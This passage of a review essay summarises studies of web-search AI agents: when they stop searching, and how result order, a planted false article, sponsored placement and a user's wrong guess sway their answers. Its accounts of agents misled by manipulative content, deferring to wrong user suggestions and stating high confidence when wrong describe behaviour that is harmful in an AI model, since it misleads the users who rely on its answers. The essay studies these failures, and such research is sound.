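This is less wasteful than it sounds, because the average question has only 6.1 evidence documents. An agent that runs 32 searches, the average for gpt-oss-120b, can therefore have at most about six productive episodes on a typical question. Even if it finds every document, at least 80% of its episodes will add no new evidence. A search can also be useful without finding marked evidence. In the bird question, for example, Kimi K2.6 checked and ruled out several wrong states before reaching Idaho.

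By the end of the fifth episode, the agents had found roughly half of the evidence they would find in their first 25. At that point, GLM 5.1 had found a gold document in 51.9% of its runs and Tongyi DeepResearch in 28.8%. After 25 episodes, the share of questions for which each agent had found a gold document was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final share, so late searches sometimes succeed, but not often.

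Liu and Zhu used this pattern to estimate what would happen if the harness stopped every run after *K* episodes:

estimated accuracy at *K* = (right answers that would survive the cap) / 830

With a cap of *K* episodes, a right answer counts as kept if the agent found its first gold document by episode *K*. It also counts as kept if the agent never found a gold document, on the reasoning that the cap couldn't have made the agent miss one. The agents would keep between 86.3% and 92.4% of their right answers with a cap of 20 episodes, and between 97.0% and 99.8% with a cap of 40.

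The estimate assumes that an agent stopped early would give the same answer as after the full run. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that this is optimistic. An agent might find its first gold document in episode 18 but need episode 25 to understand it or to rule out another candidate. Even on this estimate, an agent that answers 70% of questions correctly would fall to about 60–65%. The cap would also save little on a typical question, since the median run has between 14 and 33 searches, and most of the savings would come from the longest runs.

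### Do long failed runs show bad stopping?

The runs that ended in a wrong answer were on average 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in a right one. One could argue from this that agents are bad at knowing when to stop:

1. In wrong runs, the last new evidence arrives only slightly later than in right runs, by 0.6 to 6.7 episodes on average.
2. The agent nevertheless goes on searching after that point for 3.0 to 6.1 times as long as in right runs.
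3. The extra searches add no evidence, and the answer is still wrong at the end.
4. An agent with good judgment would notice that its searches had stopped helping, and would stop.

The first two premises are measurements. The third is true by definition for the evidence, because Liu and Zhu identify the last useful search by looking back over the finished run. Any later search must therefore have added nothing. The agent is still mid-run, so after five fruitless searches it can't determine whether a sixth will find the missing document.

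The fourth premise is therefore the weak one, and Liu and Zhu themselves raise the main objection to it. In 48% to 64% of wrong runs, the agent never found a gold document because of its queries. If it had stopped earlier, it would have had to guess or give no answer. The benchmark gives no credit for a wrong or missing answer, so the agent had little to lose by trying again.

We should also expect failed searches to be longer even if agents stop sensibly, because agents can stop once they find the answer. Harder questions could also lead to longer runs and more errors. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because even on the same question, agents that answered correctly made fewer searches than those that answered incorrectly.

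Whether to continue depends on the chance *p* that another search will lead to the answer, the value *V* of having it, and the cost *c* of the search. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

*p* × *V* > *c*

On the benchmark, *c* is close to zero until the run approaches a limit, so another search is worthwhile even when *p* is small. When a user is paying for the searches and waiting for an answer, *c* is higher, and the same agent should stop sooner. A long run is therefore not enough to establish that the agent stopped too late.

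The argument is stronger once an agent has found a gold document, because between 57.9% and 74.0% of later episodes added no new evidence. Some of those episodes were probably reasonable checks, since the agent isn't told that annotators have marked the document as sufficient. But further searching can use up the space the agent needs to finish.

Tongyi DeepResearch, which often ran out of context space before answering, is the clearest case. Liu and Zhu write that these unfinished runs had often already found a gold document, and their percentages imply that about 38% had. Stopping to answer sooner might have saved some of those runs. The other 62% needed better queries, or at least a way to keep searching without filling the context. Search results took up 85% of Tongyi DeepResearch's accumulated text, so discarding old results would free much more space than opening fewer pages.

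Liu and Zhu recommend that agents stop when they have sufficient evidence, and change direction if they stop finding new evidence before then. This is sensible, but an agent on the web has no gold labels, so it has to judge for itself whether its evidence is sufficient, and it may be wrong.

### Stopping at the first acceptable option

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in online shopping. They built nine simulated marketplaces where an agent uses a web browser to compare products and buy one. Each request includes requirements, such as a maximum price, and preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one product meets all the requirements and is best on every preference.

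The agents shopped in two versions of each marketplace, with the same products and prices. One version used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement and rankings that favour certain products, to promote products other than the best one. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without these techniques and 17.3% with them.

In a harder set of tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol had to choose from 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It bought the best one in 90.0% of runs without the sales techniques, but in none of the 50 runs with them. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. No run reached the harness's 250-step limit, so the agent chose to stop. Li and colleagues call this premature search closure.

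Another experiment suggests that a product's position affects whether agents buy it, not just whether they notice it. The researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents had opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they opened its page in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

Agents can also see a good range of products but stop before checking an important fact. In one test, the search results showed only a product's base price, and the price of the version the user needed was on the product's page. GPT-5.6-Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, each time choosing the one with the misleadingly low base price.

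On the harder tasks, instructions to search broadly and verify the choice raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate only from zero to 13.3%. Li and colleagues then gave the agent a fixed written version of the user's request and an optional tool for checking its choice before buying. To use the tool, the agent had to show from the pages it had seen that its search was complete and that no missing fact could change the result. The agent succeeded in 80.0% of runs with both additions and in 66.7% with the tool alone.

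GPT-5.6-Sol was therefore able to search the catalogue properly, but didn't do so by default when the first page contained something acceptable. The comparison with both additions had only 15 runs per condition. The tool also suits a shop much better than the open web, because a shop can display the total number of products or result pages, which lets the agent prove that it has covered them all, while there is no such total for everything written about a bridge.

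This test is also deliberately difficult because the sales techniques never promote the best product. Real shops sometimes promote a product that suits the user.

### Models that give up early

Yu and colleagues looked for premature stopping in tasks closer to ordinary web research. They ran GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model for research agents, with the same harness, search tools and page-reading tools. The tasks came from four benchmarks with short, checkable answers: BrowseComp; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; the text-only questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants; and XBench-DS, a Chinese benchmark that requires several rounds of searching. GPT-5 read each run alongside the correct answer and labelled the errors.

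| Benchmark | Tasks | Premature stops: GPT-5-mini | Premature stops: MiroThinker | Right answers: GPT-5-mini | Right answers: MiroThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 100 | 20 | 4 | 15% | 17% |
| BrowseComp-zh | 100 | 38 | 1 | 29% | 42% |
| GAIA | 103 | 41 | 12 | 56% | 63% |
| XBench-DS | 100 | 75 | 1 | 41% | 73% |

On all four benchmarks, GPT-5-mini stopped prematurely far more often than MiroThinker and answered fewer questions correctly. MiroThinker's lead was largest on XBench-DS, where GPT-5-mini stopped early most often. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole lead to persistence.

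On every benchmark, MiroThinker also overlooked useful information in its results more often than GPT-5-mini did. Both models did badly on BrowseComp, where their most common error was writing poor queries. Searching for longer would probably have helped less there unless the queries also improved.

The labels are less certain than the counts suggest. GPT-5 had the right answer when it labelled the runs, so it could easily identify which further search would have helped, while the agent had to decide without that knowledge. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini had 75 premature stops but only 59 wrong answers, so at least 16 of the runs labelled as premature stops ended in right answers. GPT-5-mini may have guessed well or already known the answer, or GPT-5 may have required more evidence than the question needed.

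MiroThinker's labels add up to 106 on BrowseComp and 96 on BrowseComp-zh, although each has 100 tasks. This discrepancy is too small to explain the difference in premature stopping.

Earlier products could stop too soon on one question and persist too long on another. *Deep Research - When to Persist and When to Adapt?* (FutureSearch, 2025) describes two cases from FutureSearch's own tests of web research tools. One question asked for the original source of a claim about a shortage of US cybersecurity workers. The claim credited a site called CyberSeek. OpenAI's deep research tool couldn't read the site's interactive map, gave up, and cited the claim itself as the source. Perplexity's tool kept searching and found the right answer, a company called Lightcast.

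The other question asked for the number of excess deaths per million people in the UK by the end of 2023, according to the website Our World in Data. Perplexity's tool ran six versions of much the same query and kept getting the same four or five sources. It recognised that it needed the site's interactive graph or the underlying data, but never got either. OpenAI's tool considered looking at posts by the site's authors, which might have helped, but didn't. The two examples show that persistence can help on one question and be useless on another. However, they were selected and date from February 2025, so they don't show how often such failures happen or how current products behave.

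### Whether the kind of task explains the difference

BrowseComp-Plus agents often search for longer than is useful, while the shopping agents stop almost immediately. The kind of task may explain the difference. A BrowseComp question has one answer that must fit every clue, so an agent can often tell that a candidate is wrong and keep looking. In an open comparison, any product that meets the requirements can pass for an answer, and the agent can't know whether a better one exists without looking further.

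The shopping results support this only in part. GPT-5.6-Sol faced the same comparison of 2,112 products with and without the sales techniques. The best product wasn't on the first page of the default order in either version, but the agent found it 90.0% of the time without the sales techniques. It also succeeded 90.0% of the time when the shop used them but offered only about 70 products. Neither an open comparison nor the sales techniques alone are therefore enough to make this agent stop early. It failed completely only when the shop promoted other products and the best one was hard to reach.

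Agents can also stop too early when a question has one checkable answer. GPT-5-mini often did so, as did OpenAI's early tool in the CyberSeek case. The model matters, since MiroThinker rarely stopped prematurely on the same tasks with the same tools. The questions matter too. GPT-5-mini's premature stops rose from 20 on BrowseComp to 75 on XBench-DS, although both ask for short answers.

A better explanation may be that agents search until they find something that looks good enough. The failed shopping runs were short because the first page offered a product that looked acceptable. Many failed BrowseComp-Plus runs were long because nothing the agent found fitted the clues. Models may also differ in how much evidence they need, which could explain the gap between GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker.

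This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies was designed to test it, and they differ in their models, tools and scoring. A direct test would give the same agent the same questions, with and without a plausible wrong answer among the early results, and compare how long it searched. If the explanation is right, agents should stop sooner when the wrong answer is present, even though they have less reason to stop.

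## How the first result and the first hypothesis affect the answer

Suppose a local blog wrongly says that the Orrisby bridge reopened in June 2019, and the agent repeats this in its answer. The blog may have misled the agent just by appearing in the results, at any rank, or because it was the first result. Or the user may have said they thought the bridge reopened in June, and the agent looked for pages that agreed.

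Telling these explanations apart takes three comparisons. Researchers measure the effect of a false page by running the same question with and without it. They measure the effect of rank by reordering the same pages, and the effect of a prior belief by changing only what they tell the agent before it searches. On the live web, all three factors often occur together, because a common mistake can appear on many pages, rank highly and be what the user already believes.

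### One false article at the top of the results

In the Synthetic Web experiment, Shah and Ozgur added a false article and ranked it first at the same time. They asked agents 587 questions about invented worlds, with and without the false article. The agents could search again and open any article, using tools for up to 100 rounds. Shah and Ozgur prompted them to be skeptical and to compare sources.

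One question asks for the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents. The correct answer is $2.5 million, and at least four articles on different sites give that figure. A false article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up study, and calls $2.5 million a common mistake based on an early draft of the law. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

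Across all the questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when the false article was present. The other models did worse in both conditions: o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1 from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly even without the false article, so their accuracy could not fall much when it was present.

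GPT-5 did not search less, on average, when a plausible false article appeared at the top of its results. It made 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.45 under ordinary conditions. If agents search until something looks good enough, the false article should have made them stop sooner. The average could combine opposite changes, with some runs ending early and others continuing because the sources disagreed. Many failed runs had only one or two tool calls, but in one GPT-5 made 162 calls while trying to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order. The average does suggest that the contradiction prompted little extra checking.

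The agents also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and it stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. Two standard measures of how well confidence matched accuracy got worse for all four models that could do the task. A user reading the stated confidence would have had little warning that the answer was wrong.

People did much better, scoring 93% with the false article and 98% without it. But the sample was only 50 questions from one of the worlds. Participants also saw each question in both conditions, with other questions in between, so some may have remembered an answer from the first time.

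The experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-5's 46.9-point drop is due to rank, because the ordinary condition doesn't contain the false article. Measuring the effect of rank would require a comparison with the same article in, say, fifth or tenth place. If accuracy were still about 18%, the article's content would explain the drop and its rank would hardly matter. That is plausible, since the example article includes precise figures and an explanation of why other sources disagree. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat the top result as the strongest evidence, but they call this a hypothesis and leave testing it to later work. Models released after 2025 may be less easily fooled than the ones they tested.

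Search can also make answers worse when the pages are real. *SafeSearch* (2025) compares the yes-or-no answers an agent gives when it can use Google Search with those it gives without any tools. In most of the cases its researchers reviewed by hand, the agent became more inclined to acknowledge risky medical treatments after searching, often because it had retrieved unreliable pages such as anecdotal blogs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank either.

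### Changing only the order

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) made the comparison that the Synthetic Web experiment lacks. They tested ten models in fictional worlds of 19 to 29 documents each. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, and two name Maren Morrow.

The first search always returned the same three documents: one naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow, and one unrelated. In one condition the Morrow document came first, and in the other it swapped places with the Ashdown document. Xiao and Yu ran each model on up to 200 such pairs and calculated the effect of order as

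Δ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*Z*ᵢ(wrong first) − *Z*ᵢ(right first)]

Here *n* is the number of worlds with a usable answer in both conditions. *Z*ᵢ is 1 if the agent gives the wrong name in world *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and Σᵢ adds up the differences over all the worlds. Each world is compared with itself, so a hard question can't make one order look worse than the other.

Claude Opus 5, for example, gave the wrong name in 61 of 200 worlds when the wrong document came first. Its effect of 26 percentage points implies that it gave the wrong name in 9 of 200 when the right document came first, because (61 − 9)/200 = 0.26.

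| Model | Effect of order when searching (points) | Effect of order with all evidence supplied (points) | Searching runs in which the model declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
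| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Nine of the ten models gave the wrong name significantly more often when the document supporting it came first. The exception was Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that the effect of document order on it could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points.

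A small effect doesn't necessarily mean that a model isn't swayed by the first result. GLM-5 usually reported that the sources conflicted and didn't choose a name, which counts as not giving the wrong name. When the wrong document came first, it chose a name in only about 17 runs, and nearly all of those choices were wrong.

The third column comes from a version without search. Xiao and Yu put all five relevant documents in the prompt, with either a right or a wrong one first and the others shuffled. The order had almost no effect on how often any model except Qwen3-Next gave the wrong name.

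The two versions differ in the evidence available to agents, so the greater sensitivity to order when agents had to search may not be due to searching itself. When searching, agents had only three tool calls, and each search and each opened document used one. An agent that searched once and opened two relevant documents, one supporting each name, had no calls left to discover that three documents in the full collection supported Ashdown and two supported the other name. In the version without search, agents could see that majority.

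The majority is also nearly the only clue to which name is right. When Xiao and Yu showed Haiku 4.5 pairs of texts, one for each name, it sorted them correctly into the right and wrong groups only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that has read one document on each side therefore has little basis for choosing, and it is reasonable to decline, as GLM-5 usually did. The order effect partly measures how models choose when the evidence is evenly balanced.

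The call limit seems to matter most for Opus 5. In an early version of the experiment, agents could exceed the limit by sending several calls at once, and Opus 5's effect was 7 points. When Xiao and Yu applied the limit to every call, the effect rose to 36 points. No other model's effect changed by more than 8 points between the two versions. Both versions inserted a document at the top instead of swapping two, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the table. But every model's effect was positive in every version.

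Li and colleagues' shopping experiment suggests the same thing without such a tight limit. Agents began buying an inferior product once it moved near the top, but it moved to a sponsored slot, so they may have responded to the sponsorship as well as the position.

### Errors before and after opening the right page

Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 both gave the wrong name more often when the wrong document came first. In that order, Opus 5 gave the wrong name only when it hadn't opened the right document. It left that document unopened in 142 of 200 runs and gave the wrong name in 43% of those. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 runs but still gave the wrong name in 66% of them.

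MiniMax seems to have favoured whichever name came first. Based on the published rates, it gave the wrong name in about 69% of runs when that name came first and about 3% when it came second. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly, giving the wrong name in 69% of the runs where it had opened the right document.

Liu and Zhu would probably classify both kinds of error as utilization gaps, because the right document was in the results. But the two errors need different fixes. Opus 5 might improve if its harness required it to open every relevant result, while MiniMax already opens them and needs a better way to decide between conflicting sources.

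The comparison between opened and unopened documents is only descriptive. The agents chose what to open, so runs in which Opus 5 opened the right document may have differed in other ways too. Opus 5's figures are also slightly too high, because the scoring rule counted some answers as errors when they mentioned the wrong name without choosing it. Removing the cases that Xiao and Yu found lowers Opus 5's order effect from 26 to 23 points, and its error rate when it didn't open the right document from 43% to 37%.

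### Starting from a dead end

The work an agent has already done can also commit it to a direction. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that take four steps, such as which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The useful route goes from the event to a delegation, then to its leader, and then to the organisation she founded. Another route, through the event's organising committee, does not lead to the answer.

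Before the agent started, the researchers filled its history with up to ten made-up searches along the useless route and told it to continue. It then had 12 tool calls of its own. They counted the agent as changing direction if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the useful route, regardless of whether its answer was right.

Xiao and Yu also tested a neutral history of the same structure and nearly the same length, because a long history might distract an agent whatever it contains. Qwen3-Next changed direction in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history, and 23.5% with a history of ten dead-end searches. Having any history therefore accounted for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead-end searches accounted for the other 63.5.

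For seven other models, the dead end accounted for a smaller drop of 3.6 to 17.4 points. MiniMax, the model most affected by order, showed no drop. A model's sensitivity to the first result therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will persist with a failed approach. Xiao and Yu couldn't run this test on Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks fabricated histories.

People sometimes persist with a failing plan because they feel responsible for it. An experiment tested for a similar effect in agents by describing the same searches either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. The content of the searches mattered, but who had supposedly made them made no significant difference for any model.

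In a further test, the agents ran the misleading searches themselves. The search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end and then returned to normal. Opus 5 almost always made a sixth search, and in 85% of those runs it changed direction. Haiku 4.5 made a sixth search in only 39% of runs, and Qwen3-Next in 12.5%. Some agents therefore never had a chance to recover, which looks more like stopping too early than attachment to earlier work.

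### Starting from a wrong hypothesis

To test the effect of a prior belief, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest an answer. In one example, the user asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one version, the user adds that they think it may have been Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The right answer is Dagny Vantiel. Three documents support each name, but those for Vantiel are firsthand records from the time, while those for Corvane were written later. Agents could make up to eight tool calls.

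The wrong suggestion made no significant difference to Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because of its missing responses. The table shows the results for the other six models, with each pair of percentages listed first without the suggestion and then with it.

| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Runs in which a search returned evidence for the right name | Runs in which the agent opened such evidence |
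|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly stopped finding the evidence. The share of Luna's queries that contained the wrong name rose from 14% to 79%, and the search tool, which matches keywords, returned pages about that name. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna preferred evidence that agreed with the user or just copied the name into its queries. A modern search engine might return a page that corrects the mistake even if the query contains it, so this failure could be less common on the live web.

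Qwen3-Next usually still found evidence for the right name but often didn't open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 usually opened it but sometimes gave the wrong name anyway. MiniMax gave the wrong name in 45% of the runs where it opened the evidence, compared with 23% when the user suggested nothing.

This may come from the agent treating the user as reliable or tending to agree with them, rather than from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A correct suggestion generally improved accuracy, by up to 30.5 points for Luna, so giving some weight to a user's belief is sensible if users are usually right.

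Asking the agents to state a hypothesis before searching made little difference. Only GLM-5 changed significantly, with its accuracy rising by 9.5 points. But the questions asked who wrote invented books, so the models could not have learned an answer in training. The result may not apply to questions for which a model has learned a wrong answer.

### Telling agents to look for opposing evidence

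Xiao and Yu tried to correct wrong hypotheses by telling agents to look for evidence against them. They tested this on six models that had received a wrong suggestion. They also tried telling the agents to open at least one source for each candidate answer they had seen.

| Model | Told to search for opposing evidence: opened it / accuracy | Told to read both sides: opened it / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
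| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 / +40.0 | +21.0 / +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 / +30.0 | +20.0 / +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 / +23.0 | +4.0 / +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 / +30.1 | +0.5 / +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 / −1.0 | −1.0 / −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 / −10.5 | +4.0 / −12.5 |

All the figures are changes in percentage points. For the two GPT-5.6 models, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount as the rate at which they opened opposing evidence, as one would expect if finding the evidence had been their main problem. GLM-5 already opened such evidence without the instruction, which probably helped by making it give that evidence more weight.

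MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often when told to search for it, and became less accurate. One possible reason is that the instruction also makes an agent that is already leaning towards the right name look for evidence against it, and these worlds contain three documents that supply such evidence. Xiao and Yu don't test this explanation, and they describe all the instruction tests as exploratory. A harness that counts opened sources would still have rated MiniMax's research as more thorough with the instruction, even though its answers were wrong more often.

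### From tiny worlds to the live web

Xiao and Yu's documents typically have 17 or 18 words, and the snippets have nine, so an agent can read about half of a document without opening it. For the symposium question, the snippets include the first names of the two candidates, so Opus 5 could often see that the sources disagreed. An ordinary web page is far longer than its snippet, so an agent that doesn't open it misses more information. But an ordinary page also has clues that the invented documents lack, such as a publisher that the model may know.

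In these worlds the researchers also set the order of results without regard to the truth, so following it is never justified. A real search engine tries to put the most relevant pages first. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) argues that even a perfectly rational person's choices would depend on the position of the results. An agent on the live web may therefore be right to open the top result first, and even to trust it slightly more, as long as it revises its answer when better evidence contradicts that result.

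Language models do not favour the first item in every kind of list. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models and people chose from randomly ordered lists. Most of the models showed little preference for early positions, and people showed more. However, the task did not involve searching or test whether a false page has more influence when it is listed first.

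In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether the order of real search results affects which pages an agent cites. They had GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions using the search service Exa, which returned five results per query. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages it first saw in first place and 42.8% of those it first saw in fifth. The gap may reflect a strong preference for the top result, but the top pages may also have been the most relevant.

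To test whether a page's position affects its chance of being cited, Selvam and Ghosh chose 113 pairs of pages that came from the same searches and supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages in the record of the run, kept everything else the same, and had the model write the final answer again. A page was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited when it came above the other, but this result was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests they had run. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the difference was zero, with a margin of about 5 points either way. Most of the 42-point gap therefore probably comes from relevance, though the figures can't simply be subtracted because they describe different sets of pages.

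These results don't contradict Xiao and Yu's. The two pages agreed, so their order could change which one the agent credited but couldn't make the answer wrong. The agent also received up to 10,000 characters of each page, so the test was closer to the version of Xiao and Yu's experiment that supplied all the evidence, where order hardly mattered. All the searches had already taken place, so the order couldn't affect what the agent searched for next.

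In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an open research agent real documents on 36 debate topics, ranked either the supporting or the opposing documents first, and let it keep searching. The two runs in each pair differed in this ranking but began with the same query. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs, and the sequence of documents read differed in 75.0%. The researchers kept the random choices the same within each pair and reused the model's response whenever its input was identical, so these differences came from the ranking order.

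Xiao and colleagues also scored each document from −1 for opposing the claim to +1 for supporting it. The average score of the first two documents that the agent read differed by 0.58 between the two orders, over a quarter of the full scale. Part of this difference was built in, because the agent only partly controlled which documents it read. The researchers' software selected them with probabilities that depended partly on rank. The researchers scored the evidence that the agent read, not its final report, and an agent that reads mostly one side could still notice the imbalance and point it out in the report.

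## Which sources agents prefer

Apart from its rank, an agent may favour a page because of the site it comes from. The claim that agents favour "good" or "well-known" sites is too vague to test, because those words cover four different qualities. Popularity is how many people visit a site. Familiarity is how often the site appeared in the model's training data. Authority is a publisher's standing to settle a question, such as a council's on its own accounts. Reliability is how often what a site publishes is true.

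A source's popularity, authority, reliability and familiarity to the model often go together, but not always. For example, a thread on a busy boating forum might put the cost of the Orrisby bridge repair at about £2 million, while the council's audited accounts, a PDF that only a few dozen people have opened, give £2.6 million. The forum is more popular and probably more familiar to the model, but the accounts have more authority and are more reliable on this question. A source with more authority can also be less reliable. If the council announced that the bridge would reopen in spring 2019, but a forum member sailed up to it that June and found it shut, the forum member's report would be more reliable than the announcement.

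### What the engine returns and what the agent picks

A site appears in an answer only if the search engine returns it and the agent picks it. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 search results and cites 200 of them, and one site supplies 10% of the results and 20% of the citations.

| | Results | Citations | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| This site | 100 | 40 | 40.0% |
| All other sites | 900 | 160 | 17.8% |

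The agent cites this site's pages 2.25 times as often as other pages. The site's name could be the reason, but the pages may also have ranked higher or answered the questions better.

We can't tell from the 10% alone whether the engine favours the site. The engine returns the site too often if it holds 2% of the useful pages on these subjects, but too rarely if it holds 30%. The agent may also have influenced the results by naming the site in its queries.

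Citation counts alone would hide these differences. A site with 30% of the results and 30% of the citations appears in more answers than the site in the table, but the agent shows no preference for it. Making that site appear less often would require changing the search engine or the queries.

### Popular sites in everyday chats

Amani and colleagues examined search results and citations in the donated chat histories. Ten domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were prominent on both platforms and ranked highly in DeepSeek's results. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, was prominent only on DeepSeek.

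The researchers write in their main text that Reddit and YouTube are completely absent from Claude's results, but in an appendix they list both among the sites that dominate results on all four platforms. The two sites were probably missing only from Claude's top ten, which leaned towards programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow.

The most common domains differed between models even in the test with identical prompts, so the differences don't come only from what users ask. Claude's users, for example, may have asked more programming questions. In that test, the ten most common domains supplied 47.8% of the results for GPT-5.3-chat and 29% for Grok-4.3. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on only 140 prompts, though, so a few subjects could account for much of its higher figure. Each model also wrote its own queries, so the difference may not come entirely from the search engines.

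The next table shows how much of what the engines returned the chatbots cited in the donated chats.

| Platform | Results per reply | Cited addresses per reply | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

ChatGPT cites only about one page fewer per reply than DeepSeek, but a much smaller share of its results, mostly because it receives more of them. Grok cites far less than the others in its app. However, Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% of its results when the researchers used it through the API, so the low figure probably reflects the app or the older models in the donated chats. These counts miss pages that can influence an answer without being cited.

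Amani and colleagues then looked up each domain's position on the Tranco list, a public ranking of websites by popularity. Cited pages tended to come from higher-ranked domains than the search results as a whole. The researchers conclude that agents prefer "more authoritative" sources, although in a later summary they write "more popular", which is what the list measures. Reddit ranks far above any small council's website, even though the council is a more authoritative source on its own accounts. The ranking also applies to a whole domain, so careful and careless Reddit posts get the same rank.

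ChatGPT's tendency to cite popular sites was stronger among addresses that hadn't appeared in the search results. Claude showed no such difference. ChatGPT presumably supplied these addresses from memory, and most of the common ones were Wikipedia pages. This fits a preference for familiar sites, since a model is more likely to remember addresses that appeared often in its training data. For pages that did appear in the results, popular sites may have ranked higher or been more relevant, and chat histories aren't enough to distinguish these explanations from a preference for familiar sites.

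### Changing the name of the site

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tried to separate them. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers. Each search returned up to ten results from the web, and the agent selected those that suited the request. A language model that couldn't see the site names judged which of the user's requirements each result met.

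The researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. They reran each list with the results rotated, so that every result appeared once in every position, and compared results only when they were in the same position.

Counting how often each site won would flatter a site that mostly competed with sites agents rarely choose. Song and colleagues therefore used all the comparisons together to estimate a strength for each site. If *r* is a site's strength and an average site has a strength of 1, their preference score is equivalent to

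τ = (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1 + ν√*r*)

The three terms in the denominator represent the agent selecting only this site's result, only the average site's result, and both or neither. ν is larger when the agent often selects both or neither. For example, if *r* is 4 and ν is 5, the agent selects only this site's result 4/15 of the time and only the average site's 1/15 of the time. The score is the difference, 3/15, or 20 percentage points.

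All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in each kind of search. Among the four most common sites in each kind of search, 110 of the 144 model-site pairs showed a statistically significant preference or aversion. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

The models largely agreed on which sites to prefer. All 12 preferred Walmart, with scores from 11 to 25 points. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. Both are very well-known hotel booking sites, so popularity and familiarity don't easily explain the difference. The results from the two sites may have differed in ways the list of requirements didn't capture, such as how fully they described each hotel.

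Agents sometimes chose a result from a preferred site over a better result. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met exactly one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents selected the worse one 68% of the time in the median case. They selected the worse one 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

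This contrast doesn't measure the effect of a site's name, partly because the researchers used the same runs to decide which sites agents preferred. If agents chose a site's results for their fuller descriptions, the site would count as preferred, and those descriptions would also make agents more likely to choose its worse results.

In one of two further experiments on this problem, the researchers hid the site names and web addresses in the same lists of results, then restored them. Restoring them raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. In most models, the web address alone produced over 80% of the change. These shifts are small compared with the median scores of +15 and −18, so much of the original preference probably came from the content of the results, although those medians cover only the most common sites.

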